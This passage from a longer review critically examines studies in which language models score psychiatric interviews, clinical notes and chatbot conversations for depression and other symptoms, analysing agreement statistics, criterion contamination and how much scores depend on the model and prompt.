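The distribution of the patients' scores explains part of this pattern. The psychiatrists gave 1,082 scores of 1, just below the threshold for significance, and 657 scores of 2, just above it. A model that made one-point errors upward and downward equally often would still overestimate in 62% of its disagreements about significance. Only Claude, at 70%, was clearly above that. Each model was also more likely to miss a symptom the psychiatrist considered significant (12% to 17% of the time) than to flag one the psychiatrist did not (4% to 7%).

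One psychiatrist reviewed all 904 disagreements without knowing which model had produced which score. The psychiatrist attributed about a third of them to ambiguous speech, meaning that the transcript did not contain enough information to determine the right score. Subtracting the definite errors from the totals shows that the model gave the higher score in 219 of these 303 cases (72%).

The most common cause of definite errors was a misapplied severity threshold, where the model misjudged how often a symptom occurred, how long it lasted or how much it affected the patient. This accounted for half of GPT-4o's definite errors and about 40% of Claude's and Gemini's. In these cases, GPT-4o scored some symptoms too high and others too low, while Claude and Gemini usually scored them too high (157 of 183 cases).

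The next most common cause of error was implicit cues, or indirect expressions of distress. The models sometimes read too much into them (51 cases) but more often missed them (138). So Claude and Gemini tended to overrate symptoms that patients described openly and underrate those they only hinted at. Another 30 errors, all overestimates, came from confusing physical symptoms with psychiatric ones, a risk with people whose cancer treatment disturbs their sleep and appetite.

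The reviewer could label a disagreement as ambiguous, as the model scoring too high, or as the model scoring too low. No category covered mistakes by the psychiatrist, although psychiatrists surely make some when they score 39 items while conducting an interview.

The models received better input than a clinic's software normally would. Each time a psychiatrist entered a rating, an app recorded the time, and the researchers used these time stamps to find the passage about that symptom. For each item, they gave the models the relevant passage along with the whole transcript, so the models did not have to search a long conversation for evidence. Assistants had also corrected the transcripts by hand. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this is a favourable setting. While developing the method, they compared this combination with the passages alone but not with the transcript alone, so it is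 unknown how much the time stamps helped.

They also told the models to score conservatively, giving a 2 or 3 only on clear evidence and a lower score whenever a symptom's frequency, duration or effect was uncertain. The overestimates occurred despite this instruction, and a neutral prompt might have produced more. The instruction may also have contributed to the missed cues, because someone who only hints at despair gives no clear evidence of how often they feel it.

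The models gave a short explanation for each score, but more thorough explanations did not mean more accurate scores. Claude's explanations quoted the most evidence and had the clearest structure. GPT-4o's ranked last on both, but its scores agreed best with the psychiatrists'. Errors tended to be larger when an explanation went further beyond what the patient said, possibly because models interpret more in difficult cases.

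### Scripted patients and written notes

In a much smaller study, *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three senior psychiatric nurses wrote the parts of ten patients, each with a correct score set in advance for every item on a 21-item version of the Hamilton depression scale. For each patient, one of the nurses played the role and another expert rated it without seeing the preset scores. GPT-4o scored each transcript three times, and the researchers averaged the results.

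GPT-4o's totals had an ICC of 0.974 with the script, against 0.992 for the human raters. GPT-4o's totals were up to six points off, while the human raters' were off by at most two. GPT-4o's ICC was close to 1 despite these errors because the scripted totals varied widely, from 2 points (almost no depression) to 27 (severe depression), with a standard deviation of about 9. In a group with a standard deviation of 4, errors of the same size would give GPT-4o an ICC of about 0.87.

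The human raters matched the script perfectly on 11 of the 21 items, while GPT-4o did so on two. GPT-4o gave every patient a 0 for weight loss, including those whose script called for a higher score. It also added up the item scores incorrectly in 10 of the 30 scorings.

Chang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o overestimated insomnia and physical symptoms. Their evidence is only five scores, each a 3 on an item with a maximum of 2, so the model went outside the scale as well as overrating the symptom.

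Other researchers have given models only the notes a doctor wrote after the interview. *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (Li, Zirikly and colleagues, 2026) used 77 notes written by psychiatrists about patients with major depression at two hospitals in Baltimore. The scale gives a single overall rating from 1 (not ill) to 7 (among the most extremely ill). Three of the co-authors, all psychiatrists, scored the notes independently, and the models were judged mainly against the average of those three scores, rounded up where necessary.

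GPT-4o's agreement with the psychiatrists' average rating, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.85. An average of three ratings is easier to agree with than a single one, so this figure doesn't show that GPT-4o is better than a psychiatrist. Its agreement with individual psychiatrists was 0.70 to 0.83, similar to their agreement with each other (0.77 to 0.78). Meta's Llama 4 was weaker, at 0.50 to 0.68.

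GPT-4o scored higher than the psychiatrists' average on 22 notes and lower on nine, and it differed by only one point on all but one of these. Rounding cannot explain the overestimates, because rounding the psychiatrists' average up makes it harder to exceed. Li and colleagues read the notes and found that GPT-4o had often overestimated severity by giving too much weight to one or two striking findings or by counting anxiety toward the severity of depression. It also tended to score hospital inpatients too high. The underestimates mostly came from notes that recorded a normal examination and mentioned symptoms only in passing, with phrases such as "low at times".

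Agreement was 0.92 for longer notes and 0.72 for shorter ones. In half of the notes, more than 81% of the text was copied from earlier notes. The study had no score from the treating doctor or questionnaire from the patient, so it tested only whether readers of the same note reach the same conclusion.

### Symptoms that the interview does not cover

An interviewer may never ask about a particular symptom, and a transcript cannot show how someone moves. A rater then has to guess, assume the symptom is absent, or decline to answer.

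*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers. A trained actor improvised three interviews, as a person with depression, with mania and with schizophrenia. The models read the transcripts, and each clinician watched one to three of the videos. They marked 100 symptoms in each interview as absent, present or "not assessable", and the study scored their ratings against the unanimous verdict of three senior psychiatrists.

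The best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched the panel on 72% of items, and the average clinician matched it on 68%. Lenz and colleagues warn that this lead is probably inflated, because they chose the two models from ten, tested in several set-ups, using the same three interviews. They analysed GPT-5.1 further and found no statistically significant difference in any individual interview after correcting for multiple tests. GPT-5.1's answers were also majority votes over three runs. When the clinicians are pooled in a similar way, by taking their most common answer to each item, they match the panel on 77% of items, more than either model.

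The researchers describe the clinicians as too ready to infer symptoms and GPT-5.1 as too cautious, but their counts only partly support this. The clinicians' pooled answers gave a verdict on 44 items that the panel considered impossible to judge, and GPT-5.1 gave one on 33. GPT-5.1 stood out for marking 28 items as not assessable that the panel called absent, a mistake the clinicians made three times. It also reported 9 symptoms that were not there, compared with 14 for the clinicians.

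Some of the caution was reasonable for a rater without video. Rating nine of the symptoms, such as restlessness and reduced emotional expression, depends on watching the patient. GPT-5.1 marked these as not assessable in 17 of 27 cases. The main results cover only whether symptoms were present, not whether the models rated severity too high or too low.

Chen, Horga and Escola (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores in Patients At-Risk*, first released in 2025, tested OpenAI's o3-mini on data from people at high risk of schizophrenia. The model had to give a number for every symptom. Clinicians had rated the 409 participants on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, which has 24 items scored from 1 (absent) to 7. In the main analysis, the model read 374 English transcripts of a semi-structured interview about psychotic symptoms and 238 of open-ended conversations.

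The model's average total was 36 from the semi-structured interviews, close to the clinicians' 38, but only 28 from the open conversations. The lowest possible total is 24, so the model's average from the open conversations was about 4 points above the minimum, compared with 14 for the clinicians' average. The only item the model clearly overestimated was disorganised thinking, in the semi-structured interviews. It underestimated anxiety and depression in both kinds of interview, and in the open conversations it also underestimated guilt, suspiciousness and hallucinations. Chen and colleagues suggest that the open conversations often did not touch on these symptoms, which the model then scored as absent.

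This failure is not visible in one of the study's measures of agreement, concordance, which is the proportion of item scores within one point of the clinician's. Median concordance was higher for the open conversations (0.88) than for the semi-structured interviews (0.84), even though the results for the open conversations were worse. Most symptoms in this group were absent or mild, so a score of 1 was rarely more than a point off.

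The ICC of 0.73 for the semi-structured interviews also makes the agreement look stronger than it is, because Chen and colleagues used the consistency form for an average of several ratings. The equivalent for a single rating is about 0.57, close to the correlation of 0.58 between the model's totals and the clinicians'. They compare their result with an ICC of 0.70 between human raters in a 1993 study, but that study did not report which form it used, so the claim that the model approaches human reliability is uncertain.

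For the 153 people with an earlier visit, the clinician's previous score predicted the current one more accurately than the model did from the current transcript alone. The model was more accurate than the previous score alone when it also received that score. With both the earlier transcript and score, its root mean square error was 6.3 points, compared with 7.2 for the previous score alone.

### The right order at the wrong level

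In *ADAPTS*, Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026) measured ranking and offset separately. The system, made by the company Deliberate Solutions, divides a rating scale into its items. For each item, a separate model call searches the whole transcript for evidence, writes a justification and gives a score. The company's researchers tested it with five models on 204 interviews, 121 with people treated for eating disorders and 83 from a depression study. They left out items that require seeing the patient. They compared the models' scores with the median of at least two clinicians' ratings in the eating disorder group, and mostly with a single clinician's rating in the depression group. The interviewers had asked the scales' own questions, which makes agreement easier.

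On the Hamilton depression scale, the models' totals correlated with the clinicians' at 0.80 to 0.85, but the absolute-agreement ICCs were lower, at 0.74 to 0.80. Average errors were 3.2 to 4.4 points. On the Hamilton anxiety scale, the best model, Gemini, had an ICC of 0.93 and an average error of 2.2 points. Llama's anxiety totals correlated moderately with the clinicians', at 0.62, but were off by an average of 16.6 points, and their ICC was only 0.21.

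The models generally overrated insomnia and anxiety on the depression scale, whereas o3-mini underrated anxiety in people at risk of schizophrenia. Models therefore do not consistently overrate or underrate a given symptom. They can overrate anxiety when an interview asks about it directly, but they have nothing to overrate when a conversation never mentions it.

For four of the five models, scores for psychological anxiety on the depression scale correlated with the clinicians' at only 0.20 to 0.32, while scores for anxious mood on the anxiety scale, from the same interviews, correlated at 0.66 to 0.76. The transcripts evidently contained useful information about anxiety, so missing evidence cannot fully explain the errors on the depression scale's anxiety item. The problem was probably in how the models or the clinicians applied that scale's rules.

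Vail and colleagues tried to correct the offsets in the models' scores by adding clinicians' unwritten conventions to the prompt, such as not counting insomnia with an obvious outside cause. They report in the abstract that absolute agreement then reached 0.877, but that number is a correlation in the results table. The best absolute-agreement ICC was 0.844. Absolute agreement improved for two models, stayed the same for one and fell for Gemini and Claude. Adding the conventions improved ranking for all five models but did not reliably correct the offsets.

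The researchers also asked a senior clinician to re-rate the interviews on which the system and the original rater disagreed most. The system's totals differed from the senior clinician's by a combined 22 points, and the original rater's by 26. That gap is too small to show that the system was better, but the result does show that when a model and a clinician disagree badly, the clinician's score may be as far off as the model's. Kim and colleagues' error categories left out this possibility.

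### Distress in conversations with chatbots

Companies that run chatbots have to recognise distress without an interviewer or a rating scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company cautions that such rare conversations are hard to detect, and that finding a useful share of them means accepting some false alarms. It does not publish how many cases it misses or how many of its flags are wrong.

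According to the same announcement, clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether the chatbot's replies were desirable, not on whether users were in distress. These raw percentages include agreement by chance. If the clinicians approved of half the replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.42 to 0.54.

Later announcements include little data on accuracy. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that record warning signs for use in later conversations. In internal tests, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, but the announcement includes no figure for clinicians' agreement. Anthropic runs a small model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with sources of help. The company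 has published how often Claude responds appropriately in tests, but not how accurate the scanning model is.

Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, gave more detail about their own company's risk detector, though they tested it on simulated users. Five psychologists labelled 662 conversations as safe, as showing a risk of self-harm or as showing a risk of harm to others. They mostly agreed on whether someone was at risk but agreed less on when the risk began (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79 for whole conversations and 0.60 for individual messages). In the 400 conversations used to test it, the detector flagged 92% of the risky ones and cleared 85% of the safe ones. It flagged the risk later than the psychologists did in 35% of the risky conversations and earlier in 2%.

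These results depend on how the researchers combined the psychologists' opinions. They counted a conversation as risky if even one psychologist saw a risk. Under a majority vote, the share of "harm to others" warnings counted as correct fell from 84% to 55%.

Raw agreement can also be high simply because danger is rare. Sword Health, the company behind the detector, describes another dataset in which clinical experts all agreed on 94.4% of messages. Alpha was only 0.57, because 96.3% of the messages were safe and the experts could often agree by chance.

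Another problem for a detector in everyday use is that serious risks are rare. If 1,500 of a million conversations involved a serious risk, a detector with the accuracy that Areias and colleagues report would find 1,380 of them and raise about 150,000 false alarms. There would probably be fewer false alarms in ordinary conversations, since even the safe test conversations were based on posts about mental health. Still, accuracy on a test set in which two thirds of conversations are risky is a poor guide to how many warnings would be correct in everyday use.

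Unlike these company tests, *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) asked users how they felt. The researchers collected 187,093 real conversations from 766 people who had also completed the PHQ-8, 195 of whom scored 10 or more. The best of several simple statistical models, which used counts of different types of words, predicted who had reached that threshold with an AUC of only 0.591. Of the people it flagged, 34% had scored 10 or more, compared with 25% of all participants.

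A language model that read the full conversations might do better, but it would have limited material, because even among people who scored 10 or more, only 5.7% of conversations were about mental health. ChatGPT suggested professional help at nearly the same rate to people above and below the threshold (16.9% and 16.0% of the health-related exchanges the researchers examined).

### Agreement with a trained observer

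Matching a clinician is useful in itself. A drug trial that already relies on Hamilton ratings could use a model to check its raters, and a hospital could use one to score thousands of old notes that contain no rating. For both uses, the right comparison is the rating a trained clinician would have given. The better models now come close to that rating when the interview or note covers the symptoms being rated.

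These studies do not show whether the models' scores reflect what patients feel. The nurses in the Hamilton study and the actor in the simulated interviews were not depressed, so a script or a panel had to define how ill they were supposed to be. The ADAPTS interviews and the studies of cancer patients and people at risk of schizophrenia involved real patients, but the researchers compared the models only with clinicians.

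Claude flagged 1.2 more symptoms per cancer patient than the psychiatrists did. The extra symptoms could be false alarms or distress that the psychiatrists underrated, as clinicians often do with pain and the side effects of cancer treatment. Fine-tuning a model on clinicians' scores would remove the difference in either case.

The same problem arises in Kim and colleagues' study, where the reviewing psychiatrist could not settle 303 ambiguous disagreements from the transcripts. The patients might have been able to say how often in the past two weeks they had felt what the item described and how much it had affected them. If each patient had rated the same 39 items on the day of the interview, the researchers could have counted how often the patient's answer was closer to the model's score and how often to the psychiatrist's.

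## Models predicting patients' own depression questionnaires

A model that agrees with clinicians may share their errors, so some researchers compare its predictions with patients' self-reports instead. Usually, the model reads an interview transcript and predicts the person's total score on the PHQ-8, which ranges from 0 to 24. Researchers report the average size of the error in points, or how well the predictions identify people who scored 10 or more.

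### The DAIC-WOZ interviews

Much of this work uses one set of 189 interviews, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ). The participants were veterans and other adults from the Los Angeles area. Each sat alone in a room and talked for 5 to 20 minutes with Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen. A person in another room secretly controlled Ellie. The interviews began with neutral questions, moved on to symptoms and events related to depression and post-traumatic stress, and ended with lighter questions. An extended version, E-DAIC, adds 86 interviews in which software controlled Ellie.

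Participants completed the PHQ-8 before they met Ellie, according to *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026). In DAIC-WOZ, 57 of the 189 people (30%) scored 10 or more.

*A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a review in which 73 of 131 published performance figures came from DAIC-WOZ or a dataset derived from it. The official test set of E-DAIC, one of these datasets, has only 56 people. Ishikawa and Duke ranked 96 simple models both on that test set and by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some of the other 219 people for testing. The top model in cross-validation ranked 20th on the official test set, and the top model on the official test set ranked 41st in cross-validation. A lead of a few tenths of a point on this test set is therefore weak evidence that one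 model is better than another.

Another weakness is that a model can predict scores from Ellie's questions without learning much from the participant's answers. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026), which trains models on users' own questionnaire scores, cites a 2024 finding that many DAIC-WOZ models get their accuracy from Ellie's scripted prompts. A model trained on whole transcripts can pick up on which questions she asked and in what order, such as a series of questions about the participant's mental health history.

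### From named factors to a score

Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, divided the task into two steps. Meta's Llama 3.1 first read each transcript and answered 23 questions, one at a time, on a scale from 0 to 10. Eight questions covered the symptoms on the PHQ-8, and five covered language patterns, such as how negative the person sounded. The other ten covered cognitive distortions, which are habits of thought such as taking one failure as the start of a series.

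A linear regression then turned the 23 answers into a predicted total:

$$\text{predicted PHQ-8} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{23}x_{23}$$

Each $x$ is one of Llama's answers and each $b$ is a fixed weight. The researchers chose the weights that best fitted the self-reports of 140 people, then tested the formula on 46 others from DAIC-WOZ. The formula shows which answers raised or lowered a prediction.

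| What the regression used | Average error on 46 people (points) |
|---|---|
| All 23 answers | 2.91 |
| Eight symptoms only | 2.97 |
| Five language patterns only | 3.40 |
| One question about overall severity | 3.51 |
| Ten cognitive distortions only | 3.60 |
| Ten questions unrelated to depression | 5.12 |

The formula did equally well on the 86 additional E-DAIC interviews, with an average error of 2.86. However, rewording the prompt raised the error on the 46 people to 3.22.

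Asking the model about separate symptoms clearly worked better than asking it for overall severity, but adding the 15 questions about language and thinking reduced the error by only 0.06 points. The five most influential answers were about low mood, negative tone, sleep, positive tone and dwelling on the negative. Each had a correlation with the predicted total of 0.82 to 0.89 in absolute value, so they must overlap heavily, and all five may largely reflect how unhappy the person sounded.

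Some scores also measure less than their names suggest. Llama gave 137 of the 140 people the same score, an 8, for how much they talked about themselves. Its scores for slowed or restless movement were not significantly related to what people reported on the questionnaire, which is unsurprising because the model reads only text.

Models do worse when they fill in the questionnaire item by item without training on real scores. *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening* (Teferra, Perivolaris and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models on 100 DAIC-WOZ interviews. GPT-4o matched the participant's answer most often, 48.9% of the time. When the four possible answers were reduced to two, it was right 75.9% of the time, also the highest of the seven. But its Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.25, the lowest of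 the seven.

### An error of three points near the threshold

An average error of 2.91 on a 24-point scale matters most for people whose totals are close to 10, the screening threshold. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation would be about 3.6. Someone who reported a total of 12 would then have a 29% chance of a prediction below 10, and someone who reported 8 would have the same chance of a prediction of 10 or more. At 15, where moderately severe depression begins, the model would still predict a total below 10 for about one person in twelve.

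Real errors are worse than this for people with more severe depression, because predictions for them tend to be too low. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, describe a purpose-built system that combines a person's words, voice and face. Its average error on the 56 people in E-DAIC's official test set was 3.30 points, close to the 3.07 that Lee, Han and Woo's method reached on a 56-person subset of the same interviews. The system overestimated people with totals of 0 to 4 by 2.4 points on average and underestimated those with totals of 10 to 19 by 2.3 to 2.5. A typical person with a total of 12 would therefore get a prediction of about 9.6, which is below the threshold.

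As a result, the system missed 10 of the 21 people who had scored 10 or more, including three with totals between 16 and 19. It still ranked people well, with an AUC of 0.89. A lower threshold for the predictions would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. When Tang and colleagues chose a new threshold on a separate group of 56 people, the results did not improve. Adding voice and face data did not help either. Text alone gave a root mean square error of 4.08, compared with 4.13 for text, voice and face together. Voice alone and face alone did about as well as predicting the average score for everyone.

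### When the interview contains the answer

Text carries nearly all of the useful information, so it matters which parts a model uses. Ishikawa and Duke compared passages in which E-DAIC participants talked a lot about symptoms with passages in which they hardly did. Text-based models scored much higher on the symptom-heavy passages, while audio-based models scored about the same on both. A model's accuracy may therefore depend on whether someone has already asked the patient about their symptoms.

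Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, tested this directly by interviewing each of 110 university students in two ways. The students first completed the PHQ-9 and other questionnaires on a computer. They then answered 31 broad questions about their education, relationships, health and plans in a life-history interview. Finally, they answered ten yes-or-no questions in a structured interview about depression in the past two weeks, such as whether they had trouble sleeping. Their score on the structured interview was the number of "yes" answers, from 0 to 10.

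Three models, all now several generations old, read each transcript separately and judged whether each of the ten symptoms was present. The researchers also gave the models the PHQ-9 items and compared the resulting scores with the students' self-reports. The table shows the correlations.

| Predicted score and transcript | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview's score, from the structured interview | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
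| Structured interview's score, from the life history | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| PHQ-9, from the structured interview | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| PHQ-9, from the life history | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

When the models read the structured interview, they predicted its score almost perfectly. But reading it gave them almost no advantage in predicting the PHQ-9, even though the PHQ-9 covers nearly the same symptoms over the same two weeks.

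Suppose, for example, that a student sleeps badly but is embarrassed and tells the interviewer that their sleep is fine. The interviewer records the symptom as absent, and the model does the same after reading that answer in the transcript. This counts as a correct prediction, although both scores are wrong about the student's sleep. Psychologists call this problem criterion contamination, meaning that the score to be predicted (the criterion) comes from the same information that the model reads. Any misunderstanding, exaggeration or concealment in the interview enters both scores, so it cannot reduce the agreement between them.

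The correlation of 0.90 therefore measures reliability, which is whether a second scorer would get the same result from the same material. Testing validity, which is whether the score reflects the student's depression, requires comparing the score with a measure from another source whose errors are at least partly separate.

The study's own figures show how little the model added. The structured interview's score correlated with the PHQ-9 at 0.58. If GPT-4 Turbo's reading of that interview contained nothing about the PHQ-9 beyond the interview's score, its expected correlation with the PHQ-9 would be 0.90 × 0.58, or 0.52. The observed figure was 0.53. For the life-history interview, the same calculation gives 0.57 × 0.58, or 0.33, but the observed correlation was 0.55. The life histories evidently contained information about how students filled in the PHQ-9 that the ten yes-or-no answers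 lacked. (The calculation is approximate, because the models used different questions for the two criteria.)

Li and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.54 with the PHQ-9 for both interviews and conclude that the structured interview's advantage collapses. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the structured interview still did better with all three models on rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores (0.58 to 0.62, compared with 0.47 to 0.55). A small advantage would make sense, since the structured interview covered every symptom and the life-history interview did not.

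The life-history interview also had some of the same problem, because it included questions about sleep, appetite and mental health. Leaving out sleep or appetite changed the correlations by at most about 0.04, so those questions do not explain the result. The students were mostly well, averaging 1.8 symptoms out of ten, so the findings may differ among patients with severe depression.

From students' life-history interviews, the models judged overall depression fairly well but identified specific symptoms poorly. Of the symptoms that GPT-4 Turbo reported, students had confirmed only 37% in the structured interview. The models often mistook past distress for present distress. Some apparent errors arose because students' answers differed between the two interviews. For example, one student described a healthy appetite in the life-history interview, then reported a change in appetite in the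 structured one.

Criterion contamination affects many of the strongest results, meaning that the text a model reads comes from the same questions or interviews as the score it predicts. Li and colleagues cite a study of 393 adults in which an algorithm read people's answers to the PHQ-9's questions and predicted their PHQ-9 scores with a correlation of 0.73. A model that read 348 people's Facebook posts predicted their scores on a depression scale with a correlation of only 0.37. Models agreed closely with psychiatrists in the Korean cancer study, and ADAPTS agreed closely with clinicians, but in both cases the models read the interviews that had produced the clinicians' ratings, so this agreement also measures reliability.

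DAIC-WOZ is a fairer test because predictions are scored against a questionnaire that participants completed separately from the interview. The task is still easier than judging everyday conversation, because Ellie, the virtual interviewer, asks about symptoms and participants have just been thinking about them.

### Psychiatrists who sided with the model

Using self-report as the criterion assumes that the patient's answers are right. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DepressLLM*, questioned this by asking psychiatrists to examine the model's most confident errors. The researchers had recorded 3,699 people in South Korea describing a happy memory and a painful one, and trained models on 80% of the transcripts to predict PHQ-9 totals. The model gives every possible total from 0 to 27 a probability. Adding up the probabilities for totals at or above a threshold gives the chance of depression,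 $P$, and the model's confidence is

$$\text{confidence} = 2 \times |P - 0.5|$$

A confidence of 0.95 therefore requires a $P$ of at least 0.975 or at most 0.025. For this analysis, the researchers used a threshold of 5, where mild depression begins, instead of the usual 10. In 16 people, the model's confidence was at least 0.95 but its prediction disagreed with the questionnaire. Two psychiatrists judged each case independently. Both agreed with the model's prediction in 12 cases, and they disagreed with each other in the other four.

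In 10 of the 12 cases, the model classified the person as depressed although they had scored below 5. These people may have under-reported their symptoms. The psychiatrists suggested that some had little awareness of their own mood or experienced distress mainly as physical symptoms. One person's attitude was "Isn't everyone like this?", which could lead someone to leave real symptoms off a questionnaire. Another mentioned sadness and depression directly in the recording, and in a case like that the questionnaire may well be less accurate than the model.

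The other explanation is that the model and the psychiatrists may make the same mistake because they judged the person from the same story. The researchers had asked for a painful memory, so the story was almost certain to contain signs of distress. But the PHQ-9 covers only the past two weeks, and someone can give a harrowing account of their childhood and have felt well for years. Anyone who hears only that account could easily overestimate the person's present distress. Agreement between the model and the psychiatrists would then be no more independent than agreement between two people scoring the same structured interview.

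The psychiatrists' comments support this explanation in most of the ten cases. In seven, they noted that the model had given too much weight to the past or that the recording contained too little about the person's current mood. One person had talked about a son who had died, and the psychiatrists remarked that words of distress were to be expected. In another case, they said there was too little content to assess mood but still called the model's judgment appropriate because the person had suffered in childhood. A hard childhood raises the risk of depression, but it doesn't show that someone is depressed now.

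The review's design also favoured the model. Both psychiatrists were co-authors who had helped design the study, and Moon and colleagues do not describe hiding the model's answers from them. The psychiatrists examined only cases in which the model and the questionnaire disagreed, so we cannot know how often they would have rejected the questionnaire when the model agreed with it. In the two cases where both psychiatrists agreed with the model that the person was not depressed, the questionnaire totals were 5 and 6, so an error of one or two points could explain the disagreement.

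A new diagnostic interview with each person, by a clinician who had not seen the transcript or the scores, could have helped distinguish between the two explanations. The 16 cases show that a model's confident prediction can differ from a patient's questionnaire answers, but they don't show which is usually right.

### Correct predictions without evidence

A prediction can also match the patient's answer when the transcript gives no grounds for it. If an interview never mentions sleep, a model can predict that the person sleeps well and be right, because many people do. In *EVIDIAL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They combined 271 E-DAIC interviews with interviews of 72 Chinese psychiatric patients whom clinicians had rated on the Hamilton scale. For eight symptoms per person (2,744 judgments in all), they asked whether the transcript contained enough evidence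 to decide if the symptom was present. The evidence had to concern the participant during the period the scale covers.

The interviews lacked enough evidence for 82.8% of the judgments. Evidence was sufficient for 74.1% of judgments from the Chinese interviews, but only 1.9% of those from E-DAIC. In E-DAIC, Ellie's questions touch on symptoms, but people seldom mention whether a problem occurred in the past two weeks.

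Xu and colleagues then gave three small models 87 of these judgments, using four different prompts. Depending on the model and prompt, 69% to 97% of the correct predictions lacked sufficient evidence. With the simplest prompt, each model got 52 of the 87 right, and all three were right on the same 42. Of those 42, eight had sufficient evidence for the correct answer and six had evidence for the opposite answer. Requiring the models to quote the patient did not help. Allowing them to decline when the evidence was weak led to fewer unsupported answers, but they answered only 35% to 68% of the questions.

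These percentages probably overstate the problem. Other language models judged whether the evidence was sufficient, and they never found enough to establish that a symptom was absent, so every correct "no" counted as unsupported. But even among symptoms that were present according to the questionnaire or clinician, 76% lacked sufficient evidence. Two people also labelled 120 of the judgments, with a third settling disagreements, and their labels matched the automated ones 76.5% of the time. With the human labels, an average of 79% of correct predictions were unsupported, compared with 82% with the automated labels.

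A model can estimate a patient's PHQ-8 total reasonably well from an overall impression of low mood, without direct evidence of each symptom, because depressive symptoms tend to occur together. Someone who sounds hopeless, for example, probably also sleeps badly. But if the model infers the sleep score this way, a doctor who sees "sleep: 2" in the output might prescribe something for insomnia that the patient never mentioned and does not have.

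### Following one person over time

Clinicians often care more about whether a patient is improving than about a single score. Li, He and Wu (2026), in *LONGCOUNSEL-8*, tested this with simulated clients because real counselling transcripts rarely come with a questionnaire for every session. Language models played both counsellor and client in 7,749 series of five sessions. Before each session, the researchers gave the client model a PHQ-8 score to express, using sequences of scores from real people. The criterion was this preset score, so the study did not measure anyone's actual suffering.

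The researchers tested nine versions of five methods, including Lee, Han and Woo's. On the main dataset, the average error for a single session was 2.6 to 3.3 points, better than the 3.9 from giving everyone the median score. But no version estimated the change between sessions as accurately as assuming no change, which was off by 2.48 points on average, compared with 2.71 for the best version.

An estimated change is the difference between two estimates, so it contains the errors of both. If each session's error has a standard deviation of $s$ and the two errors correlate at $\rho$, the error in the change has a standard deviation of

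$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

If the errors in two sessions are unrelated, the error in the estimated change between them is about 1.4 times the error for one session. A model that always scored the same client three points too low would track their progress perfectly, because the errors would cancel. The tested methods' errors did not cancel well enough to track progress.

Always predicting no change is hard to beat on average error because most changes were small, but it would never detect a recovery. Without access to earlier sessions, the methods identified the direction of 72% to 84% of changes of five points or more. They were much worse at detecting when a client crossed the threshold of 10, catching at most 33% of crossings on the main dataset and 40% on another. Most crossings involve scores close to 10, and a method has to place both sessions on the correct side of the threshold to detect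 one.

Real clients could be harder to score, because the simulated ones followed cues designed to express their symptoms. But real clients could also be easier to track over time, since a person's habits of speech may push every estimate in the same direction. The simulation cannot show which effect is larger.

Letting the models read earlier sessions made their estimates steadier but less responsive to change. When clients improved by about seven points, Lee, Han and Woo's method estimated an average drop of 2.3 points from each session alone, but only 0.4 points when it also read the earlier ones. When clients worsened by the same amount, it estimated a rise of 2.0 points from each session alone and 1.5 points with the earlier ones. Symptoms described in earlier sessions probably kept the estimates high after clients had recovered.

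## How far the score depends on the model and the prompt

A clinic that uses a language model to score interviews has to choose the model, the prompt and the answer format. Most studies try only a few combinations of these, so their results can't show how much another reasonable combination would have changed the scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial for researchers who use models to rate language learners, describes the usual practice as comparing one set-up with human raters and, increasingly, checking that repeated runs give consistent scores.

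Baihan Lin of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tried many more combinations in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, released in October 2026.

### One interview, 880 raters

The study used the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews, with the participants' own PHQ-8 totals as the criterion. It combined every option in this table.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
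| Model | 11 models that anyone can download, with 1 to 21 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) |
| Wording of the task | Five |
| Text | The participant's speech only, or the whole conversation |
| Form of the answer | Eight symptom scores given as digits, as letters or as letters in reverse order, or one overall total |
| Reading the answer | The most likely answer, or an average weighted by probability |

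The options can be combined in 880 ways, and Lin treats each combination as a separate rater. For each question, the software recorded the probability that the model gave to each possible answer, instead of having the model write one out. If a model gives probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% to the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, its most likely answer is 2 and its weighted average is 1.9.

One participant reported a PHQ-8 total of 5, well below the screening threshold of 10, but half of the 880 raters scored that person at 10 or more. The raters never all agreed on whether a participant reached the threshold. For 91% of participants, between 20% and 80% of the raters scored them at or above it.

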